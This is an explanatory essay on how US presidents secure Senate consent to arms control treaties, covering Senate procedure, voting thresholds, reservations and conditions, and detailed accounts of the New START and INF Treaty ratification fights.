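# How presidents win Senate consent to arms control treaties: conditions, side payments and endorsements

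## How the Senate votes on a treaty and how often it has agreed

The US Constitution lets a president make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree to it. Arms control treaties, which limit or ban weapons, follow this procedure. Since 1963 presidents have brought the Senate agreements on nuclear testing, missiles and chemical weapons, and it has consented to most of them. *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, counts around 20 signed agreements in the sixty years to 2015 that affected American weapons programs or military activities, one of which the Senate voted down.

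That count shows little about how hard the yes votes were to get. Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a president needs votes from the other party. Some of those senators want something first, such as a promise written into the resolution they vote on or money for weapons the treaty doesn't limit. The Senate's rules determine which senators have the leverage to make such demands.

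Strictly speaking, the Senate gives its "advice and consent" to a treaty, and ratification is the president's later, final act, which binds the United States. Newspapers nonetheless write that the Senate "ratifies" treaties, as does the headline of Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010).

### From submission to ratification

The president sends the signed treaty to the Senate with supporting papers. An old rule makes every treaty secret when it arrives, but the Senate normally lifts the secrecy at once and refers the treaty to its Foreign Relations Committee. After any hearings, the committee can report the treaty back favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation, or it can decline to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026).

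A reported treaty goes onto the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations awaiting the full Senate, and waits there for a day. The majority leader then moves that the Senate go into executive session to take up the treaty. Senators cannot debate this motion, so opponents cannot filibuster it.

Floor debate has two stages. In the first, senators consider the text of the treaty and may amend it as they would a bill. This stage is dangerous for a president because the other country has signed the original text, so a change means a new negotiation. Amendments that threaten a treaty in this way are called "killer amendments." In the second stage, the Senate considers the resolution of ratification, the document that grants consent. Rule XXX, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 112th Congress*, bars amendments to the treaty text at this point unless every senator agrees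 to allow them. Senators may still attach reservations, understandings, declarations and other conditions to the resolution, some of which bind the president and some of which only record an opinion.

The Senate often skips the first stage by unanimous consent, but one objection is enough to keep it. In May 1988, conservatives used this stage to try to rewrite the INF Treaty on Soviet and American missiles, but failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails* describes several days of stalling before the defeat, which annoyed both parties.

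The Senate votes last on the resolution, including everything senators have attached to it. If it passes, the president may ratify the treaty, or decline to if the Senate has attached something unacceptable. Once both countries have ratified a two-country treaty, they exchange instruments of ratification.

### Holding a treaty without a vote

These rules set no deadline for the committee to act. The chairman sets its agenda and can decline to schedule a treaty he dislikes. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired Foreign Relations in the late 1990s, kept the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in committee for almost two years without hearings, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favors such treaties.

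Treaties remain before the Senate when a Congress ends, whereas unpassed bills lapse every two years. Under Rule XXX, however, proceedings on a treaty end with each Congress and start over in the next "as if no proceedings had previously been had thereon." A treaty that the committee never reported stays with the committee. One that reached the floor but did not get a final vote in time goes back to the committee, which has to report it again.

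The Senate can take many years to act on a treaty. Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, in 1974. It was reported favorably in February 1987 and was still waiting in May 1988, according to the U.S. Senate's Executive Calendar for that month. The Senate consented only in 1990, by 98 votes to none. GPO's *Treaties*, a chapter in the Senate's book of precedents, records that when the Senate cleared out a batch of old treaties, some dated back to 1910.

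A majority of senators can formally remove a treaty from committee by passing a resolution to discharge the committee. But a single objection delays that resolution by a day, senators can debate it at length, and the majority leader controls the floor time it needs. I would not count on it working against a chairman who has the leader's support.

A majority leader can also rush a treaty to a vote. In the autumn of 1999 Trent Lott, the Republican leader, brought the test ban to a quick vote that he expected its supporters to lose. The committees held all their hearings within three days, only one of them in Foreign Relations. Both parties then looked for a way to postpone the vote, most likely until 2001. But the Senate had already scheduled it, and only the consent of all 100 senators could stop it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear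 Testing*. Conservatives refused to give theirs.

After an election that has gone against the president, opponents can also threaten to delay a pending treaty until a Senate more favorable to them takes office. In November 2010, after Republicans had gained six Senate seats, the Arizona Republican Jon Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish New START, Obama's treaty with Russia, before the new members arrived. A Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up."

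### Who can add a price and who can remove one

The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so a treaty needs 67 votes when all 100 senators vote and fewer when some are absent. The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) lists 71 yeas, 26 nays and three absent Republicans on New START. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and had six to spare. If the three absentees had voted no, it would have needed 67 and had four to spare.

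A treaty passes if it gets at least two yeas for every nay. An opponent's absence therefore reduces the number of yeas the president needs by two, so absences matter more here than on ordinary business. Under a Senate custom called pairing, absent senators on opposite sides cancel each other out. On treaties, two absent supporters pair with one absent opponent.

(Whether a senator who answers "present" counts is a slightly awkward question. Robert Byrd did so on the test ban in 1999, when the vote was 48 to 51. The USIS's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a government news report, gave the target as 67; the formula that the presiding officer used for New START, "present and voting," would make it 66. Nothing turned on it.)

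Almost every vote before the final one takes a simple majority, including votes on amendments to the text, conditions on the resolution of ratification and motions to strike a condition that the committee has proposed. The chair advised in 1978 that a simple majority could even replace the whole resolution with another. Postponing a treaty indefinitely, however, takes two-thirds because it disposes of the treaty for good. A majority can still vote to send a treaty back to the president.

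Cloture, the vote to end debate, requires three-fifths of all sitting senators, or 60 when no seat is vacant, even if some are absent. Once the Senate invokes cloture, 30 hours of consideration remain, and senators must dispose of every pending amendment before the final vote. The New START cloture vote carried by 67 to 28 the day before the final vote, as the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *U.S. Senate ratifies new arms reduction pact with Russia* (2010) reports, and left little doubt about the outcome.

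Put the thresholds together and the bargaining looks quite different depending on how many firm supporters the president starts with.

Suppose there are 67 or more. Then nobody needs paying, at least on the floor.

A president whose side has between 51 and 66 senators can vote down any condition it dislikes and still lose the treaty. Obama was in this position in December 2010, with 58 Democrats (including two independents who sat with them). Republicans proposed to strike language on missile defense from the treaty's preamble and lost 37 to 59 (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 282*). A second change to the preamble, on shorter-range nuclear weapons, lost 32 to 60 (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 283*). But 37 senators are more than enough to defeat a treaty, so Obama needed some of them. At least eight of the 37 must have voted for the treaty, since only 29 senators voted no or were absent at the end.

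If the president has fewer than 50 supporters in the Senate, his opponents can write conditions into the resolution over his objection, and his supporters must then accept those conditions or vote against the treaty.

The middle case is the most common. Adding a condition to the resolution takes a majority, but securing a promise outside it, such as weapons funding, takes only enough holdouts to bring the total of no votes to 34. A group too small to pass an amendment can therefore still win substantial concessions, provided its members would really vote no. The pivotal senator is the 67th when all 100 are ranked from most supportive to most opposed.

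The Senate sometimes rejects conditions that its members propose. In 1963 Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, moved to make American ratification of the test ban depend on a Soviet military withdrawal from Cuba, with UN inspection. The Senate rejected the condition 17 to 75, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, and consented to the treaty without it the next day.

### The treaties and the votes

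Ten agreements supply most of the evidence on how this bargaining works.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests everywhere except underground. SALT I, which Nixon signed in 1972, consisted of two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty held each side to two missile defense sites, and the Interim Agreement limited the building of new long-range missiles for five years. Carter's SALT II of 1979 was broader and limited the quality of weapons as well as their number. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet missiles of intermediate and shorter range. START I (1991) cut both sides' long-range nuclear forces, and START II (1993) provided for deeper cuts. The Chemical Weapons Convention, also of 1993, bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires their destruction. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty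 of 1996 would extend the 1963 ban to underground tests. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 required the United States and Russia each to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the cap to 1,550.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) includes a table of Senate votes on arms control treaties by party, but several entries differ from the Senate's record. The table dates the vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, to 1970 and the vote on START I to 1994; they took place in 1969 and 1992. It gives the Moscow Treaty 94 votes, where Fox News (2015) reports 95 to 0, and dates that vote a year too early. It also shows a tenth of Democrats opposing New START, when none did. The table below corrects these errors.

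The table's dates and tallies come from Voteview's *Key Vote 88th Congress > Senate > Vote 133*, its pages on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban, and, for START I, the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress*. The exceptions are the 1972, 1990 and 1996 rows, which rely only on Kreps and colleagues. Percentages are of senators who voted yes or no. Kreps and colleagues leave out the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its party columns are empty.

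| Agreement | Signed by | Senate vote | Yeas–nays | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy (D), 1963 | 24 September 1963 | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Johnson (D), 1968 | 13 March 1969, under Nixon (R) | 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
| ABM Treaty (SALT I) | Nixon (R), 1972 | 1972 | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | Nixon (R), 1972 | 1972 | 88–2 | 96% | 100% |
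| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Nixon (R), 1974 | 1990, under G. H. W. Bush (R) | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| SALT II | Carter (D), 1979 | none | – | – | – |
| INF Treaty | Reagan (R), 1987 | 27 May 1988 | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| START I | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1991 | 1 October 1992 | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
| START II | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1993 | 1996, under Clinton (D) | 87–4 | 100% | 91% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | G. H. W. Bush (R), 1993 | 24 April 1997, under Clinton (D) | 74–26 | – | – |
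| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (D), 1996 | 13 October 1999 | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | G. W. Bush (R), 2002 | 2003 | 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | Obama (D), 2010 | 22 December 2010 | 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

Nixon sent the Interim Agreement to both houses as an executive agreement rather than a treaty in the constitutional sense, and the House approved it by 329 to 7.

In the table, Democratic support changes little after the 1960s. Republican support stays at 88% or above for every agreement signed by a Republican president for which there are party figures, but drops sharply for the two that Clinton and Obama signed. Kreps and colleagues attribute the gap largely to senators' doubts about a president they see as a dove. The gap was much smaller in 1963 and 1969, so party alone does not explain it. The Washington Times (2010) noted that New START passed with fewer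 yes votes than any earlier arms pact of its kind, and that it was the first arms deal with Russia from a Democratic administration to win Senate consent.

The Senate never voted on SALT II. The Foreign Relations Committee reported it by 9 votes to 6 in November 1979, but Carter pulled it from consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the next month. Agreements commonly fail this way, without a vote. Besides the single rejection, the Congressional Research Service counts three agreements that the Senate never voted on and would probably have rejected. The United States renegotiated only one of the three to meet the Senate's objections.

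## What reservations, understandings, declarations and conditions each bind

When senators dislike part of a treaty but want the rest, they usually leave its text alone and write their objections into the resolution of ratification. The Senate first did this in 1795, when it consented to the Jay Treaty with Britain on condition that an article on trade duties not apply to American trade in the West Indies. Other governments used to see this as a peculiar American habit, but many now do it too. *The Judicial Enforceability and Legal Effects of Treaty Reservations, Understandings, and Declarations* (Chung 2016) cites a count of 1,286 American treaties over two centuries, 195 of them with such attachments. The share of multilateral treaties with attachments rose from 11 or 12 percent in the 1960s and 1970s to 34 percent in the 2000s.

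### The four forms

A reservation changes U.S. obligations under a treaty without changing the treaty's text. When the Senate consented to a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved a U.S. right to use them where that would minimize civilian casualties and collateral damage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022). Other reservations exempt the United States from articles that send disputes to international tribunals. Because a reservation changes the terms for the other parties, international law gives them a formal right to respond.

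An understanding states how the United States interprets a term without changing the obligation. For a convention on nuclear terrorism, the Senate added an understanding that "armed conflict" does not include riots or isolated acts of violence. A president who ratifies must do so under the Senate's interpretation.

Declarations record the Senate's opinion on matters the treaty raises. Senators have used them to praise NATO while consenting to new members. Most declarations bind nobody, but an important exception is the declaration that a treaty is not "self-executing," which means people cannot enforce it in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry it out.

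A condition, in the narrow sense, requires the president to do something before or after ratifying, usually to certify a fact, send a report or consult a committee. It applies only within the American government, so the other party does not need to accept it.

The president may propose reservations, understandings, declarations or conditions when submitting the treaty. Once the Senate has voted, he must accept the whole resolution or decline to ratify. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1989 that ratifying without the Senate's conditions would presumably be grounds for impeachment.

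The Senate cannot use a condition to infringe individual rights or to take over a power that belongs to another branch. Many commentators add that a condition must relate to its treaty. Goldwater's 1963 attempt to tie the test ban to Soviet troops in Cuba would have been hard to justify by that standard.

Other governments need not accept the labels the Senate gives its statements. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a reservation as a statement meant to exclude or modify the legal effect of a provision for the country making it. A statement with that purpose is a reservation even if the Senate calls it an "understanding." The United States has never ratified the convention, but the executive branch treats it as a generally accurate account of customary law, according to the Congressional Research Service.

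### Inside the New START resolution

The final New START resolution, in the Congressional Record, contains 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations. It has no reservations, probably because Russia would have had to agree to them.

| Form | In committee, September 2010 | Final, December 2010 | Effect that the resolution gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | 0 | 0 | – | – |
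| Condition | 10 | 14 | Binds the president | Certify, before the treaty takes effect and every year after, that the United States can monitor Russian compliance |
| Understanding | 3 | 3 | Goes into the instrument of ratification that Russia receives | The treaty limits missile defenses only by a ban on converting launchers |
| Declaration | 13 | 12 | Expresses the Senate's intent | The president should continue the Nunn-Lugar program, which helps Russia secure and dismantle weapons |

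The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's figures come from its *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic* (2010). Between the committee's vote and the final vote, the Senate added four conditions, which dealt with replacing American missiles, submarines and bombers; two new buildings for the nuclear weapons complex; missile defense; and tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms that New START does not limit.

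The missing declaration was about tactical weapons. It had only called on the president to pursue an agreement with Russia about them. James Risch, an Idaho Republican, tried to replace it in committee and lost by 7 votes to 12. By December, a condition had taken its place. Before the treaty could take effect, Obama had to certify that the United States would seek to open talks with Russia within a year of the treaty taking effect. He then had to report annually until there was an agreement. The condition bound him to seek talks but could not make Russia negotiate.

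The understanding on missile defense has four parts. It identifies Article V as the treaty's only limit on deploying missile defenses, and it states that any further limit would need an amendment with the Senate's consent. Article V stops each side from converting launchers for long-range missiles into launchers for missile interceptors, or the reverse. Russia had stated on 7 April 2010 that it might withdraw if American defenses grew enough to threaten its nuclear forces. The understanding denies that this statement creates any legal obligation, and denies the same of the treaty's preamble, which sets out the two countries' shared views. The understanding does not change American obligations, but the Russian government received it in the same instrument that brought the treaty into force.

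The resolution's headings can also mislead. In Condition 9, the part about funding the nuclear weapons complex at the level Obama's ten-year plan proposed is only "the sense of the Senate," the usual formula for an opinion, so it does not oblige the United States to spend that money. The condition does require the president to report to Congress within 60 days if appropriations fall short, and to explain whether remaining in the treaty is still in the national interest. Declaration 8, despite its label, refers to a binding condition on treaty interpretation that the Senate attached to the INF Treaty in 1988 and regards as covering all later treaties.

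### Killer amendments

None of these 29 provisions changed the text that Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had signed, so Obama could ratify the treaty without reopening negotiations with Russia.

Republicans also tried to change the treaty's text, beginning with the preamble. It noted an "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms, and opponents feared that Russia would use the phrase against American missile defenses. John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, moved in committee to strike the language and lost by 6 votes to 13. John McCain of Arizona proposed the change on the Senate floor on 18 December, and the next day Risch proposed adding a passage linking tactical and long-range weapons. Both proposals lost by more than 20 votes.

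Senators on both sides knew that the preamble was not binding. But its wording had been negotiated with Moscow, so changing it would have sent the treaty back to the negotiators, as AFP (2010) explained after McCain's vote. John Kerry, the committee's Democratic chairman, called Risch's proposal a "treaty killer" for this reason, according to the Ploughshares Fund's *New START Moves Toward Final Votes as "Treaty-Killing" Amendments Fail* (2010). Democrats used the same argument to defeat three more amendments on 20 December. The next day, Kyl asked the Senate whether the United States was "just to be a rubber stamp," RFE/RL (2010) reported.

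He had a point, because Kerry's argument would defeat any change to the text, however sensible, and it makes the Senate's power to amend look rather theoretical. Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican who voted no, denied that amending a treaty kills it. He cited the first START treaty, which he said the Senate had refused to accept until it got a better version. This is a poor example, because the big change between signature in 1991 and the Senate's vote in 1992 was the breakup of the Soviet Union, after which Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had to join the treaty.

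Nobody knows whether Russia would have given up the sentence McCain wanted to remove. Given its April 2010 statement, it would probably have wanted something in exchange. Delay would also have extended the period without inspections, since START's inspections ended when that treaty expired in December 2009.

Four days later, the Senate addressed McCain's objection in the resolution instead. It accepted, without a roll call, the missile defense condition and the understanding's sentence about the preamble, which McCain had proposed with Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut independent, and Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican. The condition required Obama to certify to the Senate, and tell Russia when the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification, that the United States would keep improving its missile defenses. He also had to convey the American view that this would not justify a Russian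 withdrawal.

McCain thought the result was better than the original text, which he considered bad. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904* (2010), he complained that the condition's message would not reach the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, and argued that the sentence should have been removed from the preamble. He then voted against the treaty.

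The difference between conditions and amendments mattered again in 2015, during the dispute over the nuclear agreement with Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), opponents pointed out that Congress had "rejected or altered hundreds of international agreements" and argued that it could insist on a better one. Conditions like those on New START are weak evidence that it could, since they required almost nothing of the other party.

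### How other governments answer

In a two-country treaty, the other government can refuse to exchange instruments of ratification if it objects to what the Senate has attached. Treaties with many parties need more elaborate rules because each party responds to a reservation separately.

If a party accepts a reservation, the obligation changes between that party and the reserving country. Silence for a year counts as acceptance. If a party objects, the treaty normally still takes effect between the two countries, but without the provisions that the reservation concerns. The objecting country can keep the treaty from taking effect between them if it definitely says so. Where a treaty makes sense only if everyone performs all of it, a reservation has no effect until every party accepts it.

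Some treaties forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles. Senators can then insist on understandings, declarations and conditions, or refuse consent, but they cannot exempt the United States from an article and still have it join the treaty.

A country cannot avoid a treaty's ban on reservations by calling its reservation a declaration. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bans most reservations but allows declarations that leave its legal effect unchanged. On ratifying it, Romania declared that uninhabited islands without economic life could not affect how countries divide the sea between them. In 2009, in a case between Romania and Ukraine over their Black Sea boundary, the International Court of Justice held that this declaration could not modify the convention's provisions.

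The Russian parliament also attaches conditions, and one of them kept START II from taking effect. The Senate consented to the treaty in 1996, but in 2000 the Duma made its entry into force depend on American ratification of several missile defense agreements that the two governments had reached in 1997. Formal talks on a START III also never began.

A typical Senate condition requires something of the president, who wants the treaty and can usually comply. The Duma's condition could be met only by American ratification, which put the outcome partly in the hands of senators who wanted more missile defense. In practice it worked as a killer amendment, though it left the treaty text unchanged. The Russian parliament also attached statements on missile defense to New START in January 2011, but the treaty still took effect the following month.

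### Whether courts enforce them

Senators have worried for decades that judges might ignore what the Senate attaches to a treaty. *Bond v. United States* (2014) revived the fear. Federal prosecutors had used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge a Pennsylvania woman who spread toxic chemicals on another person's property after an extramarital affair. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction, but by then some senators were asking what other conduct a treaty might cover.

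Chung reviewed about 650 American cases and 300 international ones to find out whether courts enforce the terms the Senate attaches to treaties. Of these, 73 American cases and 14 international ones were relevant. American courts almost always enforced the Senate's terms. International courts did too, except where a treaty expressly banned such terms.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on the practice directly but has relied on it. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a Mexican man sued over his arrest, partly under a UN covenant on civil and political rights. The court rejected that claim because the Senate had consented on the understanding that the covenant was not self-executing. Lower courts have likewise applied the Senate's narrow definition of torture, which requires specific intent, and one appeals court did so regardless of whether the definition was valid internationally.

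Two appeals judges have questioned in dissents whether the Senate can bind courts by declaring a treaty not self-executing. Jeffrey Howard argued in 2005 that courts must examine a treaty for themselves and cannot rely on the Senate's declaration alone. Juan Torruella went further in 2010, arguing that the Senate had exceeded its powers in declaring the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights not self-executing. No court has adopted either position.

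Scholars argue more about whether attaching these statements is right. Louis Henkin, a leading critic, charged that the United States sought the benefits of human rights treaties while taking on no obligations. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith reply that if the Senate is free to refuse a whole treaty, it must also be free to consent to part of it. Chung concludes that because courts will enforce these statements, the danger is overuse. Other countries may respond by writing more treaties that forbid them, and international courts will enforce the bans.

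The finding is reassuring for reservations and understandings but less informative about conditions in arms control treaties, because many of Chung's cases concern human rights, torture or taxes, where someone with a personal stake can sue. If a president sends the Senate a late report on Russian compliance, it is hard to see who could sue.

In 1957 a federal appeals court refused to give effect to a Senate reservation about who could develop the American share of the Niagara River's water, because it considered the matter purely domestic. The Supreme Court vacated the decision as moot, so it is not a precedent, but the same reasoning could also apply to New START's condition on funding two buildings, which is just as domestic. A president who ignored that condition would have less to fear from a judge than from senators, who vote on his budgets, nominees and next treaty.

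## The INF Treaty and the Senate's condition on later reinterpretation

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It required their countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 300 to 3,400 miles, more than 2,600 in total. These missiles carried only about 4 percent of the two countries' deployed nuclear warheads, but the treaty also let each side send inspectors to the other's missile sites on an unprecedented scale.

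Reagan did not have to struggle to find votes for the INF Treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 17 to 2, and Alan Cranston, the Senate Democrats' deputy leader, thought probably no more than 10 senators opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Ready to Compromise on Key INF Issue, Cranston Says*.

The demand for a condition came from the treaty's supporters. Most Democrats did not object to the missile cuts, but they wanted a guarantee that no president would describe the treaty to the Senate one way and later announce that it meant something else, as they believed Reagan had done with the ABM Treaty. They had the majority needed to attach a condition and could do so with little risk to the treaty. They could also use Reagan's deadline as leverage, because he wanted to exchange instruments of ratification with Gorbachev at a Moscow summit beginning on 29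 May 1988.

### The 1985 reading of the ABM Treaty

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a defense of the whole country against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars." For years the executive branch had read the ABM Treaty as banning the development and testing of space-based and other mobile defenses, and Reagan's early reports to Congress described the ban the same way. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on a Sunday television program that the treaty allowed development and testing of systems that used new technologies.

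Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that internal American memoranda from the negotiations showed that the Soviets had never agreed to the wider ban, and that Nixon officials' testimony to the Senate in 1972 was consistent with the new reading. In 1987 Sofaer blamed the error in the second claim on young lawyers on his staff and admitted that he had not reviewed the material himself. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the classified record and rejected the first claim. Nixon said in April 1988 that the Senate had been given the narrow interpretation.

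Sofaer fell back on the legal argument that a president need not follow much of what his officials told the Senate. The White House counsel, Arthur Culvahouse, stated this most clearly in a March 1988 letter. He wrote that a president had to keep to an interpretation only if the Senate had "generally understood" it, "clearly intended" it and "relied upon" it.

This sounds reasonable, but senators seldom discuss points on which everyone agrees, so there would be no record that they had relied on them. The least controversial parts of a treaty would become the easiest to reinterpret. Joseph Biden, then a Democratic senator from Delaware, and John Ritch, a Foreign Relations Committee aide, make this argument in their account of the dispute (in *The Treaty Power*, 1989). They are hardly neutral, since Biden sponsored the Senate's response, but I think theirs is the best argument on either side.

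An earlier bargain shows how much can rest on testimony. For years the Senate and the White House disagreed over whether the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 ban on using chemical weapons in war, covered tear gas and herbicides. In December 1974 Ford's arms control director told senators that the administration still thought the protocol did not cover them, but would renounce their first use in war except in specified circumstances. Ford signed the instrument of ratification the next month. *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow 1989) uses this case and others to argue that once the Senate and the president have jointly fixed a treaty's meaning in American law, neither can change it alone.

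Congress had already blocked missile defense tests that only the new reading would permit, through a provision that Nunn and Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, put in the 1987 defense authorization bill. The constitutional question remained, and Biden's allies took it up when the INF Treaty reached the Senate.

### The condition, clause by clause

The Biden condition is also called the Byrd-Biden condition, after Majority Leader Robert Byrd. Its opening words base it on "the Treaty Clauses of the Constitution." The final version has four clauses.

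| Clause | What it requires | What the same rule would have meant for the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States must interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate consented | The understanding of 1972 would govern |
| B | That understanding rests first on the treaty text and the resolution of ratification, and second on what the president and his representatives authoritatively told the Senate about the text's meaning | Testimony by Nixon's officials would count, even if no senator had remarked on it |
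| C | The United States may not adopt a different interpretation without Senate consent to a new treaty or protocol, or a new statute | Reagan would have needed a vote in Congress before adopting the new reading |
| D | Where the president and the Senate reached no common understanding, "applicable United States law" decides | Reagan's lawyers could still have argued that the 1972 record was ambiguous |

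The mention of the Constitution mattered because, without it, senators would have implied that a president was free to reinterpret any treaty that lacked such a condition, including the ABM Treaty.

According to the Foreign Relations Committee, without the condition some members would have proposed separate conditions on several points that Reagan's officials had explained in answer to questions, such as how the treaty affected tests of sea-launched cruise missiles.

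The condition could not bind the Soviet Union. If an American official told senators that the treaty banned a certain weapon, and the Soviet government read it differently, the United States would have to observe the ban while the Soviet Union ignored it. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, called this a "doctrine of two treaties." Biden and Ritch reply that Sofaer's side never produced a real example, and the committee noted that the United States could withdraw if negotiation failed. This persuades me that the problem would rarely arise, but it is less reassuring if an administration has explained a treaty carelessly and withdrawal would mean losing everything else in it.

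### The pause over inspections and future weapons

Senators used their control of the calendar to seek commitments from the Soviet Union. In early May 1988, Byrd and the leaders of the Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees refused to open the floor debate until the administration had settled four matters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Pact Debate Put Off in Jolt to Summit Hopes*. The treaty did not define a "weapon delivery vehicle." Senators doubted that the United States could verify whether the Soviets had banned "futuristic" weapons. Soviet officials seemed to be interpreting the inspection rules more narrowly than the Americans did. Senators also wanted the administration to commit to modernizing surveillance satellites, a matter for Washington alone.

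In the middle of the month, Secretary of State George Shultz spent two days in Geneva discussing the disputes with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. They settled nine disagreements about inspections in one document. In a second, the two governments agreed that the ban covered future weapons within the specified ranges as well as existing missiles, a point that had particularly worried Nunn.

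The Americans won most of the inspection disputes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Settle All INF Snags*. Their inspectors could enter every building on a base associated with the missiles, and the Soviets gave up a claimed right to veto cameras and other equipment. The Americans apparently dropped a request to inspect individual missile stages in their shipping canisters, which the Soviets said would be dangerous. The Americans also refused a Soviet demand to destroy West German Pershing missiles stored in the United States, on the grounds that they belonged to another country.

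The two governments also agreed on a definition of a weapon delivery vehicle. After Shultz and the negotiators explained the results to senators, all three committees recommended going ahead, and Byrd opened the debate.

This delay got the Senate commitments that the Soviet government had itself accepted, which the Biden condition could not do. Some Democrats complained privately that the White House should have resolved the problems when they first arose. Byrd warned on the Senate floor that if the Senate found it had been "hoodwinked, outgunned, outsmarted," then "you can kiss the next treaty goodby."

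### Byrd's compromise and the final votes

In May, none of the ten attempts to change the treaty text got more than 26 votes. The serious dispute was over the Biden condition, which the committee had adopted by 12 votes to 7.

Cranston had taken charge of it while Biden recovered from surgery. He offered three versions to Richard Lugar of Indiana, a leading Republican supporter of the treaty, who opposed them all. Cranston then introduced the toughest, so that he would have something to give away on the floor. He said that he and Claiborne Pell, the committee's chairman, were willing to drop the reference to the Constitution, which the White House especially disliked. (Biden and Ritch, by contrast, recall that the condition's supporters stood fast on this.)

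On 25 May Byrd introduced a substitute without the constitutional reference. It provided that any interpretation departing from the common understanding would have no force "unless lawfully made." Howard Baker, Reagan's chief of staff and a former Senate majority leader, stayed in Washington to negotiate after Reagan left for Europe.

Hours before the vote, William Cohen, a Maine Republican who had opposed the reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty, suggested what became clause D. It followed from the other clauses, so the Democrats gave up nothing by accepting it. But it let Republicans support the condition without declaring that the ABM record was clear, which would have meant openly confronting Reagan on missile defense.

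The Senate adopted the condition on 26 May by 72 votes to 27, with 20 Republicans in favor. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, voted for it, though he said the administration had not endorsed it. Ernest Hollings of South Carolina was the only Democrat to vote against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty* reported that the compromise had removed the reference to the Constitution. But the text that Biden and Ritch print still includes the reference, and Reagan complained about it two weeks later, so the Democrats seem to have kept even the part Cranston had been ready to trade.

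That evening Pete Wilson, a California Republican, proposed that the United States not be bound by any interpretation that did not bind the Soviet Union equally. The proposal would have undone much of the compromise. Byrd was furious and threatened that Reagan would not get his treaty in time for the summit if Republicans kept offering "Mickey Mouse amendments." The Senate set Wilson's proposal aside by 53 votes to 45, by far the closest of these votes.

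The next day Specter tried to write Culvahouse's test into the condition and lost 67 to 30. The Senate then consented to the treaty 93 to 5. Hollings voted no with four Republicans: Jesse Helms, Gordon Humphrey, Steve Symms and Malcolm Wallop. At least 20 of the 27 senators who had opposed the condition voted for the treaty with the condition attached, which is why Byrd could risk a close vote.

### Reagan's objection and the reply

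Reagan exchanged instruments of ratification with Gorbachev on 1 June and sent the Senate his objections on 10 June. His letter (Reagan Library, 1988) begins by describing the administration's efforts to inform the Senate, including testimony at more than 70 hearings, written answers to over 1,300 questions and access to 31 volumes of negotiating records.

He objected that the Senate was trying to change the law of treaty interpretation by ranking executive statements above the parties' intentions, the negotiating record and the parties' later conduct. A treaty could then mean one thing abroad and another at home. He wrote that courts would settle future disputes by their own principles, and that he could not accept that a condition "can alter the allocation of rights and duties under the Constitution."

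Pell replied that the Senate was defending the Constitution's division of power, and that nothing a president said could undo a condition once he had ratified the treaty. Nunn called the letter "entertaining but irrelevant."

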